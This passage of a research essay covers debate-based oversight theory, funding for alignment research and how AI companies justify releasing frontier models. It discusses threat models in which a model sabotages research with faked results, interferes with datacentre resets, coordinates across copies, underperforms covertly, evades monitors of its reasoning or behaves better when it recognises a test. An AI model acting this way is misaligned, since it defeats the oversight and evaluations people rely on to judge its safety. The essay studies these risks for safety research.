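A count of theorem authors misses other links. Pfau, who worked on UK AISI's debate safety case, co-authored the studies by Wells and colleagues and by Arcadia Alignment. Three of the six experiments from 2026 therefore have an author who contributed to DeepMind's or UK AISI's work on debate theory. The other three came from small groups and universities. Although the training failed, Guan and Hou's study is useful evidence here because they used the theorists' protocol without any visible tie to the theorists.

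The group of theorists has grown more than its links to experimenters have. The February 2026 paper has authors from DeepMind, UK AISI, the University of Haifa and Rutgers. Li and colleagues, who don't include Irving, come from the University of Texas at Austin, Berkeley and DeepMind. The theory therefore no longer depends on Irving, though most of it still depends on Brown-Cohen.

The experimenters also form a small circle. In Anthropic's 2023 update, Ansh Radhakrishnan thanked all three people who wrote the 2024 self-play study and six members of Khan's group, which also included Radhakrishnan. The update also thanks Irving, although he coauthored none of the eleven experiments. The conversations behind such acknowledgements may have mattered more than joint papers, but they leave almost no record.

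No bibliometric study seems to have divided oversight research into theory and experiment. The closest is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of who writes with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. The researchers chose co-authorship over citations because they think it shows real engagement with a colleague's research agenda. They counted only people with at least two papers, which left 4,564 people, or about 22%, because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse. Debate research is far smaller, with only eleven experiments, so a single new joint paper would noticeably change the result of a similar analysis.

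### Irving's and Christiano's moves

Before Resolution, Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind and UK AISI, where he was chief scientist. According to Resolution, he had an important early role in reinforcement learning from human feedback and led the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. He and Brown-Cohen kept proving theorems together while Irving worked for the British government and Brown-Cohen for Google.

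In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He returned to ARC in 2026 but still works at the center one day a week and advises AI developers. ARC's vice-president of research, Jacob Hilton, also has an experimental background. He co-wrote a 2023 paper on what happens when a model is trained too hard against an imperfect reward. Kenton and colleagues cite that paper as earlier work on reward hacking.

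These theorists know how companies train models because they used to do it, so their interest in reward hacking need not come from the laboratories' recent papers. Because Irving was a leading figure at both UK AISI and Resolution, their two plans are closer to one piece of evidence than two. UK AISI also refers theorists to ARC's list of open problems, and ARC's founder wrote the first debate paper with Irving.

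Irving and Christiano brought knowledge of the laboratories to theory groups when they moved. For a company to learn from theoretical work, it needs someone on staff who follows the proofs. In debate research, public evidence of such staff comes mainly from DeepMind.

### The Alignment Project

Funding is a better sign of commitment than an agenda, because money an organisation spends on one project can't be spent on another. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total was over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project.

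The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so about one in 13 succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

The fund's advisory board has experts from both sides, including the theoretical computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, Redwood Research head Buck Shlegeris, and a DeepMind researcher. UK AISI's staff helped the 101 shortlisted applicants sharpen their plans and their explanations of how the research would make AI safer. This may well have improved the proposals, but it could also have led applicants to describe their work in similar terms.

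One of the funded projects pairs a theory with an experiment that could contradict it, as substantive convergence requires. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Theirs should reach solutions with known probabilities, and they plan to test at a meaningful scale whether this lets them steer training towards safer ones. But the project is about training in general, and an optimiser doesn't determine which answers a supervisor should reward.

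Other projects lean towards either theory or experiment. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. UK AISI hasn't said how it divided the money between theory and experiments, and the projects are too recent to judge by their results.

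The fund's future is also uncertain. In February 2026, UK AISI said that a second round would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason for the change. Several members of the alignment team, which organised the fund, left for Resolution in the same year, but that may be a coincidence.

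### Resolution's $160 million

The largest known grant for this kind of research went to Resolution. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $108 million and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and how much computing power it needs. In total, Resolution could receive more than four times as much as the Alignment Project, which raised £27 million (about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant) for dozens of research groups.

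Resolution says Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant only six weeks after their first conversation. It had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first. Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, also supported the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues and paid for Arb Research's review, so shared funding could explain some of the shared vocabulary here too.

The grant will pay for experiments as well as proofs, but Resolution rules out large training runs. It could train small or medium-sized models to debate, but it would need a company's help to find out whether a protocol works while that company trains its strongest model. Resolution also expects that it may need good security before companies let it use their most advanced models. The grant therefore makes a handover between theorists and companies more important, though it does not guarantee one.

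### Why nobody can compare this with the companies' spending

Resolution says the grant brings the resources for rigorous alignment research closer to those of the frontier laboratories. Outsiders can't check this, because the laboratories don't publish what they spend on safety research.

DeepMind's spending on safety research can be estimated only roughly. Arb Research puts DeepMind's reported spending for 2024 at £1.3 billion, and estimates that safety teams are less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. If safety research took between 1% and 5% of that spending, it cost between £13 million and £65 million that year, which is between half and more than twice the Alignment Project's total. Even this range could be far too low, because the £1.3 billion leaves out most of the real spending, including the computing power for Gemini, and because a small safety team can use a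 lot of computing power.

The larger difficulty is deciding what to count. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on improving how models behave, mostly in company teams that adjust models after their initial training. Counting all of this as alignment research would give the companies a very large programme, but much of it also improves their products, and they would pay for it even if nobody worried about superhuman AI. Counting only research on supervising models that outperform their supervisors would give a far smaller total, perhaps smaller than Resolution's grant.

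The grants are also hard to compare with company spending, because they are one-off sums that the recipients will spend over several years, whereas companies budget by the year. For a fair comparison, the companies would have to publish their yearly spending on staff and computing power for oversight research, using the same definition of that research, keeping product work separate and showing how much went to theory. Until they do, nobody can tell whether theory's share of the money is rising or falling.

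### Why OpenAI pays for theory elsewhere

OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, enough for around 12 average grants. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that laboratories like itself are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of useful research. It wants independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, including research that "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

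This sounds like a division of labour, and it is close to Christiano's argument for a backup plan. Dividing the work this way requires a plan for passing on results, but OpenAI doesn't say which results it hopes to receive, what would lead it to use them, or who in the company would be responsible for using them.

The grant could also be a sign of substantive convergence, since OpenAI would have reason to pay for alternatives if theorists had persuaded it that its own methods might fail. However, the company doesn't credit any theorist's argument or result with changing its mind, and it doesn't mention moving staff or computing power from its existing research. It also repeats its usual case for iterative deployment.

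OpenAI's $7.5 million grant is a much bigger commitment to theory than a citation, and it will let people do theoretical work that they might not otherwise have done, whatever the company's motives were. A sceptic could still dismiss it as rhetoric. The sum is small for a company that trains frontier models, and OpenAI describes theory as work that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", which lets it praise the ideas without changing its own roadmap.

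OpenAI also says it has no influence over which projects receive the money. This protects the researchers' independence, but it means the grant isn't a request for specific work. A company that expected to need a theorem would probably describe the problem it wanted solved, as UK AISI did with its list of theoretical problems.

OpenAI's stated reason therefore fits all three readings about equally well. How it responds to the projects' results will be better evidence. If OpenAI assigned staff to test a funded idea on its own models, that would be the handover a division of labour requires. If the result then changed how OpenAI trains or supervises those models, the convergence would be substantive. If nobody at the company tried to use a promising result, that would support the sceptic.

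## The standard companies apply when they release models

OpenAI can fund theory without acting on it, but a company that releases a model has to decide that the model is safe enough. The evidence it gives for that decision shows which standard it uses when mistakes have consequences.

### A safety case built on debate

The most detailed plan for basing a release decision on oversight theory is still hypothetical. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a developer could make that a model trained by debate is safe. They describe it as the first safety case sketch to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence.

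In their example, a slightly superhuman model does AI research inside an AI company. It works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main risk they analyse is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

The safety case makes the four claims that also appear in UK AISI's research agenda, and each needs its own evidence.

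| Claim | Evidence it needs | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play well | A proof that good debaters of realistic size exist, and measurements showing that training has reached the equilibrium | A way to show that neither debater is holding back |
| Playing well means answering correctly | A proof that a short debate gives the same answer as an exhaustive one, and trials of human judges | Evidence of stability, and a limit on errors that most people share |
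| The model behaves similarly in use | Continued training on the same game, correctly set up | A method for settings where a single mistake could do great harm |
| Being right most of the time is enough | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Confidence that the model can't spread sabotage over many runs |

It is hard to show that the debaters play well. Their scores may level off because neither can improve, or because one of them never tries its best arguments, so training never reinforces those arguments. Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up much reward, but don't know how to get one. One idea is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her score hardly falls, she was probably playing as well as she could. Kenton and colleagues ran a milder version of this test when they checked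 whether Alice and Bob had stopped improving.

Nobody can check a superhuman answer directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary one that follows every argument and counterargument to the end. If each claim splits into ten parts and the debate goes five levels deep, the imaginary debate ends in 100,000 questions for the judge and the real one in a single question. A theorem can show that the two give the same answer if the argument is stable, but not that the imaginary debate would be right. People may share a bias, or a dishonest debater may shift the meaning of a word between parts of the argument, which a judge who sees only one part won't notice. Cross-examination would catch this shift, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

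Once the model is in use, it continues to debate its answers and learn from the results. This keeps its error rate from drifting, but only helps if the errors it makes before each update do little harm.

The last claim combines the two standards. Buhl and colleagues accept an average error rate, as experimenters do, and then assume that every remaining error has the worst possible outcome, as ARC would. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 1%, and that convincing sabotage would take 50 bad actions. The model's ten errors wouldn't be enough, wherever it placed them. But the argument works only if the 1% limit holds within every run. If it held only on average, the model could take 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues rely partly on resetting the datacentre to prevent coordination between runs, but acknowledge that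 a model might interfere with the reset, or that copies might coordinate without communicating.

Theorists have since supplied some of the missing proofs, but measurements of stability and exploration guarantees are still lacking. Buhl and colleagues wrote that their argument was "not strong with current techniques", which is probably still true.

Even a complete version wouldn't cover most public releases, because it only applies where a few mistakes can't do much damage. It would be more useful for the research that companies already do internally with their own models.

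More broadly, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas engineers in older safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which specifies the training and the datacentre in advance, than to the documents that companies publish with their models.

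### What Anthropic's releases rest on

Anthropic comes closest to publishing safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give reason to expect little danger, that tests before release found no dangerous and coherent goals, and that the model can't undermine those tests. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* also combines prior expectations with an alignment assessment. Both reports include the incentives in training, which debate theorems are about, among the reasons for optimism before testing begins.

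The claim that the model can't undermine the tests comes closest to a worst-case argument in these documents, because it covers a model that is trying to pass. But Anthropic supports the claim with evidence about the model's current limits, such as its unreliability on complex tasks. This evidence is reasonable for one model but gets weaker as models improve, while a proof about the training method might still hold.

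In April 2026 Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as very low, although it had seen a willingness to "perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks". The protections it listed were safer training environments, alignment assessments, monitoring and security controls. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed this to uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, some of which involved attacks on real systems. It revised its estimate in response to failures, as empirical adequacy requires, but still released the model.

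The tests are also becoming less informative. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models now score too near the top of the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research for the results to reveal much. Anthropic kept its rating for that risk at low, but with noticeably less confidence.

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that Fable has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, "which allows us to make it available to all users". Those safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model, but the judgment that the model itself won't misbehave is still based on tests and monitoring.

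A standard of empirical adequacy also has to define "adequate". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts Anthropic's low rating for misalignment but complains that the company doesn't make clear which of the numbers it gathers would cross a threshold. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of the threshold but wants to know what result would have reached it.

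Anthropic has been more exact about some other goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build an automated method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing the two. The standard is clear, but beating hundreds of people at finding jailbreaks doesn't show that none are left.

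### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on similar grounds. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company "significantly strengthened" its protections in response.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model gives in to a planted temptation, how it behaves when its search tool is broken, and how it acts in simulations of OpenAI's own coding work. Two outside groups, UK AISI and Apollo Research, also tested the model. UK AISI works on proofs as well, but it contributed testing to this release.

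Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The wording resembles ARC's, but OpenAI had already released the model based on its tests and safeguards, and the addition didn't change that decision. It is therefore better evidence that OpenAI and ARC use similar language than that they apply the same standard.

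OpenAI also called the model's underlying alignment "the main lever" for avoiding harm from misalignment, according to Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI. OpenAI treats monitoring of the model's written reasoning as an additional layer. It admitted that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Its tests may therefore be unable to confirm the alignment it mainly relies on.

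OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, calls the company's approach "defense in depth". The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds further protections for the public. If three layers each miss 10% of problems and fail independently, together they would miss only 0.1%. But if one ability, such as reasoning without writing anything down, gets a model past all three, they could still miss 10%.

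Tests sometimes change what a company releases. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening when OpenAI had switched off a separate layer of filters. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request, and it released the model on 17 November. No theorem about oversight is known to have had a comparable effect on a release.

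Google DeepMind is probably the company best placed to use theory in this way. It employs Brown-Cohen, and Buhl and colleagues note that its 2025 approach paper uses the term "incentives" argument for an asymptotic guarantee. They also list it as having committed to produce safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised similar documents. None of this commits Google DeepMind to using debate, because a safety case can rest entirely on test results. No Gemini release is publicly known to have relied on a debate argument.

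### When the model recognises the test

Test results are weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing this than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, but scored about the same on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because tests become more misleading and the problem gets harder as models improve.

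Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it judges to be real and never in those it judges to be tests. If it recognises 90% of a company's tests, then 1,000 tests will produce about one failure instead of ten, and the company will underestimate the failure rate tenfold. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct this, because the model will recognise about the same share of them.

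Anthropic has tried to measure the problem using the model's internal activity. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that this activity connects the model's awareness of a test to a choice it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic doesn't say how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that thinks a situation is artificial might behave better to pass the test, or more recklessly because nothing seems to be at stake.

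Neither company has shown that its model chooses where to make errors, which is a different ability from recognising tests. But a model would need to recognise tests to choose its errors without being caught, so the theorists' worry is less hypothetical than it was in 2021. ARC's rule against assuming that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour is meant for this case. OpenAI reported the finding and released GPT-6.2 Astra with what it called its "strongest safeguards yet". That was cautious by the standard of empirical adequacy, but under ARC's standard it would leave a plausible failure unaddressed.

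### A shift in interpretability research

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had moved further from the theorists over the past year. The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6–18 months.

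Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also has to investigate incidents, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

This change of priorities took the team further from the full explanations that a guarantee like ARC's would need. It doesn't refute ARC's approach, because the team wanted explanations that people could understand, while ARC expects that only an algorithm will read its explanations. But a team with an 18-month horizon will find it hard to spare staff for a backup plan that becomes valuable only when existing methods fail.

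One of the team's reasons does resemble the theorists' concerns. Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what it writes. Lindsey wants to examine its internal activity directly, which ARC would also recommend. However, Lindsey cites recent models and incidents as the reasons for the change, not any theoretical result.

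Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems directly and measuring progress with empirical feedback. At both companies, researchers whose work might have led towards a guarantee chose methods they could test sooner.

### Debate-like training in mathematics

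The best evidence on the other side is the large-scale "debate-like" training in mathematics that Li and colleagues mention, citing Shao and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek. In this training, models critique proofs and then critique those critiques.

A program can easily check a numerical answer but usually can't check a proof written in ordinary mathematical language. If a model grades the proof instead, it may miss a gap or report one that isn't there. A second model can catch some of those false reports, which makes the grade a better training signal.

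Having a critic check a written proof fits debate theory better than many of the laboratory experiments do. The proof's steps are written out, much as the 2023 theorem on doubly-efficient debate requires, so the critic can look for a false one. The later theorems are less relevant because they require stability, which proofs rarely have.

Even if the method fits the theory well, its designers seem at least as likely to have invented it independently as to have taken it from the theory. "Debate-like" is the theorists' description, and Li and colleagues don't claim that Shao and colleagues took anything from them. A team that had never read about debate could have arrived at the same design after noticing that its grader invented errors, as Bob did in Google DeepMind's study. The case for influence would be stronger if the designers had credited debate theory or borrowed something that practice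 alone wouldn't suggest, such as narrowing each dispute to a single step before judging it.

Shao and colleagues' method is meant to make models better at mathematics, and no company appears to have cited such training as evidence that a model is safe to release. The training could still be useful to theorists, who lack examples of debate at this scale. They could check whether the critics' scores levelled off and, if so, whether their criticisms were still true at that point.

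### A standard that nobody can meet yet

The companies can fairly reply that nobody could release a frontier model under the worst-case standard today. No existing theorem guarantees that a trained language model will behave safely. The debate theorems mostly leave out training, and ARC's results concern random networks or tiny trained ones. Buhl and colleagues, who have reason to promote safety cases based on debate, don't think theirs can yet support a strong argument. ARC also doesn't expect companies to stop using ordinary methods in the meantime.

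This explains why no company bases a release on a proof that the model is safe. A theorist could answer that failing to meet a safety standard is normally a reason to wait, but a company that waited alone would probably fall behind its competitors.

The reply does less to justify leaving worst-case reasoning out of release decisions. A company doesn't need a theorem to publish the plausible failures it can't rule out, and Anthropic already does part of this when it asks whether a model could undermine its own assessment. A company could also take the error rate from its tests, assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and ask whether the result would be tolerable, as in the last step of the debate safety case. For a model that answers a billion requests a day, an error rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 errors daily. Few public releases would pass, but the calculation would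 show how much each one depends on the model not choosing its errors.
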